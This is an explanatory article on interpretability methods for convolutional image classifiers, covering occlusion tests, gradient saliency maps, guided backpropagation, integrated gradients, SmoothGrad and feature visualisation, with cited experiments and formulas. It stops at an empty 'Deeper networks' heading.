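# Saliency maps, activation visualisation and Grad-CAM: what each shows about a convolutional network's decision, and what combining them adds

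## What a convolutional network computes and what can be asked about its decision

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image by applying small filters at every position, layer after layer. Such networks became the standard tool for recognising what a photograph shows. Transformers, a newer design, have replaced them in some uses, but convolutional networks remain common in areas such as medical imaging. A network that classifies images turns pixels into one number per label, with no explanation. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the filters by adjusting millions of weights until the outputs fit the labels of a large photo collection, and reading those weights one by one explains very little.

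Researchers have developed three families of methods for examining a network's decision. Activation visualisation shows what the network's internal units respond to. Saliency maps mark the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Class activation maps, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, mark the broad regions that support a label. These methods measure different quantities, but all three produce pictures that are easy to read as "the reason" for a decision. The differences become clear only once one knows what the network computes.

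### From pixels to class scores

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compares explanation methods on a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. "Boxer" and "tiger cat" are both labels in ImageNet, the photo collection on which most networks in this field train, so the picture has two correct answers. This makes it a useful test, because an explanation of "boxer" should differ from an explanation of "tiger cat".

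Suppose the photograph goes into the eight-layer network that Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 147 weights (7 pixels wide, 7 high and 3 colours deep). At a given position, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. The sum is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter, such as an edge at a certain slant or a blotch of colour. The filter then moves two pixels along and the calculation repeats, a process called convolution.

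Each filter uses the same weights at every position, so the network needs few weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, part of the notes for Stanford's CS231n course, gives figures for the similar network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. That network's first layer has about 35,000 parameters, and would have more than 105 million if every position had its own weights. Weight sharing assumes that an edge worth detecting in one corner of the image is worth detecting in the others.

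The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative number with zero, so a detector's output is either positive or zero. Pooling shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, moving across the map in steps of two. After a further step that evens out contrast, the first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network produces 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 numbers. Each map records how strongly one detector responded at each place in the photograph.

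The second layer applies its filters to these maps instead of to pixels. Each filter spans all the channels beneath it, so it can respond to combinations such as two edges that meet in a corner. The network repeats these steps through five convolutional layers, ending with 256 maps of 6 by 6 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph roughly 37 pixels across, though its value depends on a wider area. These later maps locate features less precisely, but the features are more abstract. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the strongest responses of a random subset of channels and found corners and colour edges in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varying poses in layer 5.

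*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article on combining explanation methods, describes a layer's output as a block of numbers whose three axes are horizontal position, vertical position and channel. A slice at one channel is a feature map, which shows where a single detector, such as one for floppy ears, responded across the image. A column at one position holds every detector's response to that spot, so the column over a dog's head might have high values for ears, snout and fur. A single cell is one activation. Every method in the field involves a choice about how to divide this block, and a heatmap that adds up all the channels at each position no longer shows which detector was responsible.

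The last layers discard the spatial arrangement by treating the 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers as one long list. This list passes through fully connected layers, in which every unit has a weight for every input. These layers produce one score for each class, such as "boxer" or "tiger cat". The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Explanation methods mostly use the score, because the probability of "tiger cat" can also rise when only the score for "boxer" falls.

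### Gradients

Most of the methods in the following sections rest on the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one of its inputs changes slightly. An image of just two pixels is enough to show what it measures. Let the score be a weighted sum of the pixel values $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$S = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradient is the pair of slopes, 1.05 and 10. Brightening the first pixel by one unit raises the score by 1.05, and brightening the second by one unit raises it by 10. If the first pixel is bright, with a value of 100, and the second is almost black, with a value of 1, the score is 115. The first pixel contributes 105 of that and the second only 10, even though the second has a much larger gradient.

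The example is adapted from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), in which Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues used two investments instead of two pixels. They call the slopes a local attribution, which describes the effect of tiny changes around the present input. The amounts 105 and 10 are a global attribution, which describes what each input adds compared with a baseline of zero. The two rankings put the pixels in opposite order here, but both are correct because they measure different things.

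For small enough changes to the image, a real network's score behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient supplies the weights. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the chosen class score and working backwards, multiplying at each step by the local slope. For a connection between two units, that slope is the connection's weight. For a ReLU, it is one if the input was positive and zero otherwise. Where several routes lead from a pixel to the score, the products along the routes add up. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives a small ReLU example in which four units receive the inputs 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the gradients arriving from above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the first input is positive, so 0.4 passes through and the other three gradients become zero.

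One backward pass computes the slopes for all 150,528 colour values of the photograph at once, so gradient methods need little computation. The pass can also stop at any layer. During training, engineers adjust the weights using the gradient of an error measure with respect to those weights. To explain a decision, they leave the weights alone and take the gradient of a class score, either with respect to the pixels for a saliency map or with respect to the activations of a late layer for Grad-CAM.

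### Four questions about one decision

With these quantities in hand, "why did the network answer tiger cat?" breaks up into several narrower questions.

| Question | What one inspects | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| What can the network detect at all? | Images, found or synthesised, that make a channel fire strongly | Activation visualisation, including feature visualisation |
| What did it detect in this photograph? | The feature maps for this photograph | Activation visualisation |
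| Where does the evidence for "tiger cat" lie? | Feature maps, weighted by their importance to that class | Class activation maps, chiefly Grad-CAM |
| What would change the "tiger cat" score? | The gradient at each pixel, or the score after covering part of the image | Saliency maps; the occlusion test |

An answer to one of these questions may not help with another. A synthesised image that excites a dog-face channel describes the network in general and does not depend on this photograph. The channel's feature map does depend on the photograph and will probably be bright over the boxer's head, but it does not show whether the channel raises, lowers or has no effect on the score for "tiger cat". *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. It uses activations to describe what the network detected, gradients to describe what would change its behaviour, and attributions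 to describe what caused its present behaviour. It estimates attributions by multiplying each activation by its gradient, which is the same calculation as in the two-pixel example, with detectors in place of pixels.

The distinctions in the table are less firm than they appear. People often read a saliency map as showing where the evidence lies, but even for a linear score they would first need to multiply it by the pixel values. For a network with many layers, that product only approximates the evidence.

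### The occlusion test

The most direct way to learn whether the network needs the cat's head is to cover it. Zeiler and Fergus used this method to test whether their network located the object or merely relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across an image, ran the network at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. The resulting map shows where covering the image lowers that probability. The importance of a patch is $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, where $x$ is the image, $x'$ is the same image with the patch covered, and $S_c$ is the score (in their case the probability) for class $c$.

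One of their images shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The network's top prediction was still "pomeranian" when the square covered most parts of the picture, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view. Two other images show why activations alone are a poor guide to a decision. In a picture of a car, the strongest layer 5 channel responded to the lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a picture of several objects, the strongest channel responded to human faces, but covering the dog lowered the probability of the correct class. These three hand-picked images show that a network may detect something strongly and hardly use it to classify the image, but they don't show how often this happens.

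Occlusion is an intervention in which the experimenter changes the input and measures the effect on the output, without approximating the network. Ancona and colleagues point out that the effect of setting a single pixel to zero exactly equals the pixel's value times the average gradient between zero and that value. A saliency map uses only the gradient at the pixel's actual value, which can differ greatly from the average when the function is strongly curved.

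In the occlusion test, moving a patch one pixel at a time over a 224-by-224 image takes about 50,000 runs of the network. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found this prohibitive and used a 29-pixel patch in steps of three pixels, which still takes 4,356 runs per image. On the cat-and-dog photograph, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained Grad-CAM maps very similar to the occlusion maps with orders of magnitude less computation.

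The map also depends on patch size. Ancona and colleagues covered one image with grey squares of different sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map that concentrated on the main subject. If a small patch hides one ear, the network may still classify the image from the other, so neither ear appears important. One remedy is to average over several sizes. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that predict how people judge the authenticity of images, combines patches of 3, 17 and 65 pixels. The map then depends less on any single patch size, but it still depends on which sizes are chosen.

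A more serious difficulty is that covering part of a photograph with a grey square makes it an unusual image. A convolutional network cannot skip a region, so it also responds to the pixel values that fill the square. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel patches in ImageNet images and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. The network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on the pattern of black squares, and it made no difference whether the hidden patches were the relevant ones. Once a quarter of the image was black, the network's answers were mostly unrelated to the original content. The team then tested LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching many of them off in varying combinations, with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations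 agreed with one another hardly better than random ones would.

These results come from images with many holes. A single grey square presumably does less damage, but when the score drops, part of the drop may still be a reaction to the square itself. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports that on medical images, where the informative patterns are subtle, the results of removal tests changed with the replacement value, and no clear criterion identified the right value. The paper rejects such tests as a way to judge explanations in its setting.

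There are partial remedies. Agarwal and Nguyen filled the hole with plausible content from a generative model. Jain and colleagues retrained the network on images with half of the patches missing, which made it far steadier, but the explanation then describes the retrained network, not the original. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the network unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs on masked inputs. This was competitive with more computationally demanding remedies on several medical benchmarks. Their image experiments used a transformer, so it is not yet clear how well the correction works for convolutional networks.

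None of this makes occlusion worse than other attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, that all of them depend on some choice about what to compare the input with or how to vary it. In occlusion, that choice is the grey square, which is at least easy to see.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

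A heatmap for "tiger cat" that covers the cat and leaves out the dog would convince most people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this quality plausibility and distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to convolutional networks. If the network had relied on the carpet, the map of the cat would be plausible but unfaithful, since a faithful map would highlight the carpet, even though that would look like a mistake.

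Molnar's chapter contains a real case of the second kind. A network classified a photograph of a dog and a book as "greyhound", but the Grad-CAM map highlighted only the area of the book. Either the map is wrong or the network used the book, and examining the picture more closely won't show which, because there is no known correct explanation to compare the map with.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to studies that measure whether explanations help people do a task. A system could highlight random but sensible-looking words whenever the model is right, and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do the task better, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the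 highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on the supposed reasons, as when a judge relies on an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending.

They also argue for assessing how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simple enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

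To evaluate heatmaps, Selvaraju and colleagues measured how closely they agreed with an occlusion map, which records how the network's output changes when part of the image is covered. This is probably the best reference available when nobody knows what the network's decision actually depends on. But the score depends on the size and colour of the covering patch, and a heatmap can score lower because the occlusion map includes the network's response to the patch itself.

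## Saliency maps: the 2013 Oxford experiment and its successors

Backpropagation gives the gradient of a class score, meaning its slope with respect to each pixel. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) at the University of Oxford used this gradient to change a blank image step by step until it scored highly for a chosen class. They also displayed the gradient for an unaltered photograph and called the result a saliency map. They trained their network, which resembled the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For 17.7% of the validation images, the correct label was not among its five best guesses.

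### The class image

The class image is the solution of an optimisation problem:

$$I^* = \arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

$S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for the image $I$, $\lVert I \rVert_2^2$ is the sum of the squared pixel values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the search could keep raising the score just by making the pixel values more extreme.

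The search starts from an image of zeros. The Oxford team had subtracted the average training image from every input, so zero stands for that average, which is close to a uniform grey, and they added it back to the finished picture. At each step, backpropagation supplies the gradient of the score and every pixel moves a little way along it, less a correction for the penalty:

$$I \leftarrow I + \eta\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - 2\lambda I\right)$$

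where $\eta$ is the step size. This is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The resulting pictures combine several aspects of a class's appearance in one frame. Later feature visualisation applies the same procedure to units inside the network.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score $S_c$ rather than the softmax probability, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, which also rises when the scores of other classes fall. If "tiger cat" and "boxer" are the only classes and both score 2, lowering "boxer" to −3 raises the probability of "tiger cat" from 0.5 to 0.993. Maximising the probability could therefore work mainly by removing signs of dogs. The team also tried this and got less distinct pictures.

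### The saliency map

The argument for the saliency map starts from a linear score, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. The score of a deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^\top (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

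Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour. The saliency map keeps the largest absolute value, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$, where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ its colour. A pixel with slopes of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 for red, green and blue gets a saliency of 0.9.

If the score were linear, the class image would be $w/2\lambda$, a picture of the weights, and the saliency map would show the absolute values of those weights. In a deep network the gradient changes with the image, so the two pictures differ. The saliency map applies only to the photograph it was computed from, while the class image describes the class in general.

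Taking the absolute value of the gradient discards whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that doing so gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest this is probably because the sign depends on context, since gradients are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. The handwritten digits in their data are always white on black, so the sign is informative and worth keeping.

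The Oxford team tested the maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet contest, where a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. A saliency map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so the team used colour to find the rest. They treated the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background, then built a colour model of each. A segmentation algorithm called GraphCut used these models to separate the object from its surroundings, and the team drew a box around the largest connected piece. They repeated the procedure for each of the network's five best guesses.

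The error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from object locations as well as labels. The Oxford network had learned only from labels, yet it beat the team's own fully supervised entry from the year before, which had an error of 50.0%. Some of the 46.4% presumably comes from misnaming the object, since the classification error was 17.7%. But GraphCut did part of the locating, and the paper gives no result for the maps without it or for a simple control such as a box in the middle of the picture. The test shows that high gradients tend to fall on the object, but it can't show whether the map is faithful, since the network may have relied on the surroundings.

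### Large gradients and saturation

Simonyan and colleagues described salient pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. This description is about sensitivity, and a pixel can have a large slope and still contribute little to the score, as the two-pixel example in the previous section showed.

A saliency map can highlight pixels that the network does not need. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gave GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network developed by Google, a photograph of a reflex camera, and it assigned "reflex camera" a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The gradients for the altered image still lay mostly outside the camera.

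They attribute this to saturation, in which the output stops responding to further evidence. For example, a unit might reach its maximum as soon as one cat's ear is visible. When two ears are visible, a slight change to either makes no difference, so the gradient at both is zero even though the ears alone cause the unit's output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points out that perturbation methods, such as the occlusion test, have the same weakness.

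Saturation turned out to be common. Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random ImageNet photographs and brightened each from black to its normal intensity. The output flattened in all thirty cases, for most images at about a fifth of normal brightness. The scores before the softmax and the activations of inner layers flattened too, so the softmax is not the only cause. The researchers suspect that gradients for important features vanish once the network has learned those features well, in which case better training would not fix the problem.

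### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus had published a related backward pass, called deconvolution, shortly before the Oxford paper. It addresses a limitation of feature maps, which show where a channel responded but not which pattern in the image set it off. To find the pattern, they chose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse:

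- To undo pooling, the method records where each largest value came from (a "switch") and puts the signal back in that place.
- A ReLU sets negative parts of the returning signal to zero.
- The layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, carry the signal down to the layer below.

The steps repeat until the signal reaches the pixels. The image patches that most activated one layer 5 channel looked to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. The reconstructions also revealed defects in the 2012 contest winner, including artefacts from filters that moved four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus used smaller filters and moved them fewer pixels at a time, and classification improved.

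Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution differs from ordinary backpropagation only at the ReLU. Let $z$ be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches it from the layer above in the backward pass. Backpropagation passes $R$ on only if $z$ is positive, whereas deconvolution passes $R$ on only if $R$ is positive, regardless of $z$.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, ran into trouble with this rule because they had built a network without pooling. It had no switches to tie the signal to a particular image, and deconvolution from the higher layers gave no sharp or recognisable structure. Their remedy, guided backpropagation, applies both conditions, so the signal passes only if $z$ and $R$ are both positive. Four made-up units show the difference:

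| $z$, forward | $R$, from above | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures, whether or not the network uses pooling. But it no longer computes the gradient of anything, and Springenberg and colleagues call its output an "imputed version" of the gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that neither guided backpropagation nor deconvolution can show negative influence, so if the boxer's head lowers the score for "tiger cat", the map won't show it. Saturation also remains a problem, because guided backpropagation sends nothing through a ReLU that is switched off.

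The sharpness is also of doubtful value. Smilkov and colleagues compared four methods by eye and found guided backpropagation the sharpest, but it often failed on images with a uniform background and was the worst at separating two objects in one picture, such as a cat and a dog. Later tests on networks with randomised weights, described below, gave stronger reasons for doubt.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

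The simplest way to move from sensitivity towards contribution is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value, as in the two-pixel example, which gives $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe this product in *Not Just A Black Box* as, for a deep network, a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. They found the resulting maps much better than plain gradients on small ImageNet pictures.

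Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values can hide features the network relies on. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the map. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't help with saturation either, because a zero gradient stays zero. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrated this with a convolutional network trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both "GATA" and "CAGATG", so they knew which patterns the method should find. In their example, gradient times input missed GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value for a reference input, found both patterns.

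Integrated gradients also use a reference, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed moving in a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the photograph $x$, and averaging the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

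$F$ is the network's output for the class, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. If the output is flat at the photograph but rose steeply on the way there, the average includes the steep part. In the reflex camera example, the high gradients lay on the camera while the image was still dark, and they moved off it only once the output had flattened.

The attributions add up to the change in output, a property called completeness:

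$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This follows from the chain rule. Along the line, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating that rate from start to finish gives the total change. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a check on the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure. With a single step and a black baseline, the method reduces to gradient times input.

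Sundararajan, Taly and Yan chose integrated gradients by stating axioms, because they did not trust experiments to distinguish a bad explanation from a badly behaved network. Their sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive some attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom under saturation. Another axiom, which DeepLIFT violates, requires that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. The straight line is the only path from baseline to image that satisfies the axioms and some further conditions, including equal treatment of interchangeable inputs.

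The axioms do not always determine how to divide credit between inputs. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3) raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line between the two points. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over both orders and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is "somewhat subjective".

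The experimental evidence mostly favours integrated gradients over the simpler versions. In their 2016 paper, the same researchers blacked out the 5,000 highest-ranked pixels in each of 150 images, and the output fell further when integrated gradients had chosen the pixels than when plain gradients had. They cautioned that such images are unnatural, which may account for part of the fall. A newer test fills in the removed pixels to limit the information revealed by the shape of the hole. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to three convolutional networks, comparing the output after removing the least important pixels first with the output after removing the most important first. On ResNet-18 the difference was 0.151 for integrated gradients and 0.108 for gradient times input, and integrated gradients also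 scored higher on the other two networks.

### The choice of baseline

The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ brings back the black ball problem, because with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero. A white baseline would do the same to white pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues chose black because it signifies the absence of objects, but they acknowledged that an image of random noise does so equally well.

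Sarpong and Commey raise the further difficulty that, near a black baseline, the straight line passes through images unlike anything in the training data, so training hasn't constrained the gradients there. Saturation makes this more serious, because if the output has mostly flattened by a fifth of normal brightness, most of the change that integrated gradients distribute among the pixels happens in those very dark images. The method therefore avoids the flat region by relying on images for which the network's behaviour is less trustworthy.

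Kim and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters, using 500 ImageNet images and ResNet-18. A map scored higher if the output rose quickly when its top pixels were revealed first and fell quickly when they were removed first. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which introduces broad structures before fine detail instead of following a straight line, scored 0.345 with a black baseline, more than twice the score of integrated gradients. With a blurred baseline it scored 0.314, only slightly higher than integrated gradients. Differences between attribution methods tested only with a black baseline may therefore be due more to the baseline than to the methods.

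A blurred baseline is not neutral either. Blurring barely changes a clear sky, so the sky gets almost no attribution even if the network used it. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations. Expected Gradients addresses this by averaging over many baselines, typically drawn from the training data. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead combines six baselines (black, white, a median colour, the average colour of the image's corners and two random images) and gives more weight to those that pass a fitness test. Averaging makes the map less dependent on any single baseline, but someone still has to choose the set.

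### Noise and SmoothGrad

Saliency maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that seem irrelevant. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the network might depend on these scattered pixels, but thought it more likely that the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. To check, they added noise too faint for a person to see to a photograph, and tracked the gradient at one pixel as the image changed gradually from clean to noisy. The gradient changed strongly, although the network classified every image along the way correctly.

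Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

$M_c$ is the gradient map for class $c$, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. On 200 random images, they found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. They made these judgements by eye, so they assessed the maps' plausibility and not their faithfulness to the network.

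Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of a photograph gives the same result as taking the gradient of the average score over those copies. The smoothed map is therefore the exact gradient of a smoother function than the one that classified the photograph, and this smoother function may not keep what matters about the original.

In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse mathematically what smoothing removes. The score can be treated as a smooth curve with small ripples. A ripple of height $a$ and frequency $\omega$, written $a\sin(\omega x)$, has a slope of up to $a\omega$, so a ripple too small to affect the classification can dominate the gradient if it is rapid enough. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple's slope by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, which removes the fastest ripples. Together,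 the two effects favour frequencies near $1/\sigma$. The noise setting therefore determines which features of the score appear in the map, and for a variant that squares the gradients, the researchers prove that two settings can produce contradictory maps. Someone who adjusts the noise until the map looks right may be choosing the explanation they expected.

The noise can also create artefacts. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that it pushes some pixel values outside the valid range for an image, and reports a proportion of this "inherent noise" of up to 12.6%.

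Another approach is to train the network differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) explains that ordinary training does nothing to keep the gradient smooth. Gradients also become more like random noise as networks get deeper. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes similar benefits from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to mislead it. Networks trained this way often have sharper and sparser gradients. However, retraining does not help explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

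Myana and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad numerically, using the recommended 50 copies and 10% noise. They revealed each image's pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's confidence rose. On ResNet-101, SmoothGrad scored 0.183 and integrated gradients 0.395. SmoothGrad also scored lower on the other five networks, and it did worse on two further measures for all six. Smilkov and colleagues, judging by eye, had ranked the two methods the other way round. Part of the gap may arise because revealing and removing pixels tests how much they contribute to the output, while SmoothGrad, like the 2013 map, measures how sensitive the output is to them. The partly revealed images are also unnatural, so the scores measure faithfulness only imperfectly. Still, the results don't support the idea that a cleaner-looking map is more accurate.

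## Activation visualisation: pictures of what the units of GoogLeNet respond to

A saliency map marks the pixels to which a score is sensitive but does not show what pattern the network detected there. Researchers use activation visualisation to look for those patterns by studying the network's internal units. Much of this work uses GoogLeNet (Inception V1), whose layers are grouped into blocks with names such as "mixed4a". Each block applies filters of several sizes in parallel. A "unit" in this literature usually means a whole channel.

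### Three views of one unit

The simplest view is the unit's feature map for a single photograph. Zeiler and Fergus checked one such map, for a picture of a dog, by running their occlusion test and recording the channel's total activity instead of the class probability. The activity fell when the square hid the dog's face, the part their reconstruction had shown. But a bright patch over a dog's head could still mean the unit detects eyes, fur, ears or a rounded outline.

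To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can run the network on a large photo collection and look at the few photographs that activate the unit most strongly, called dataset examples. Zeiler and Fergus showed nine per channel instead of one, because the differences among the nine reveal what can change while the unit still responds strongly. Dataset examples are limited because features occur together in real photographs. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so nine photographs of dogs can't show which of the two activates the unit.

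The third view is a synthesised image. It comes from the same step-by-step search as the 2013 class image, called gradient ascent, but the search starts from random noise and maximises the unit's activation instead of the class score. For channel $z$, the quantity to maximise is usually the average over its feature map:

$$a_z(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} A_{p,z}(x)$$

$A_{p,z}(x)$ is the activation at position $p$ for image $x$, and $N$ is the number of positions. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue that synthesis separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. If a unit responds only to eyes, the gradient does not favour adding the rest of the face. Researchers can also use synthesis to answer questions for which no photograph exists. When Olah et al. maximised a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit together, they got a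 black-and-white mosaic.

### Why plain gradient ascent gives noise

Without further constraints, the procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the unit nevertheless responds to strongly. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why, but they trace an important part of the problem to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers pixels 1 to 3 of a row, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are covered twice and pixels 2, 4 and 6 once, so in the backward pass pixel 3 collects twice as many contributions as pixel 4. In two dimensions, these uneven counts form a checkerboard. Pooling adds to this because it sends the gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. Every step of the ascent adds some of this pattern to the image. If the search runs long enough, traces of what the unit really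 detects also appear, but the noise dominates.

The remedies restrict the search in some way. Most of them fit one formula:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a_z(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

$R$ is a penalty on unrealistic images, $\lambda$ sets its strength, and $\tau$ is a small random transformation.

A frequency penalty makes $R$ large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in a checkerboard. Blurring the image at every step also suppresses these differences. Both methods suppress real edges too, such as the outline of an ear. An edge-preserving blur reduces this side effect a little.

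Jitter works through $\tau$. The program shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive these changes accumulate. Presumably, a pattern that depends on exact alignment with the filters' strides loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel, while an ear does not. Olah and colleagues report that even small shifts help a great deal, especially when combined with a frequency penalty.

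Learned priors constrain the search further. A second network, the generator, is trained to produce realistic images, and the search runs only among the images it can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but one can no longer tell which details came from the unit and which from the generator. Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum from unconstrained ascent to dataset examples, which are the most constrained because they are chosen from real photographs. Moving towards realism brings back the risk of misleading correlations, which synthesis was supposed to avoid.

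Olah and colleagues' own method also adjusts the strengths of wave patterns of different fineness (the image's Fourier coefficients) rather than pixels, scaled so that fine patterns develop more slowly than they otherwise would. This changes the route of the ascent but not the best possible image, which the search never reaches in practice. They couldn't determine whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different images. Most of their pictures took 2,560 steps, and before each step the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A finished picture therefore depends on these settings as well as on the unit.

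### Deeper networks

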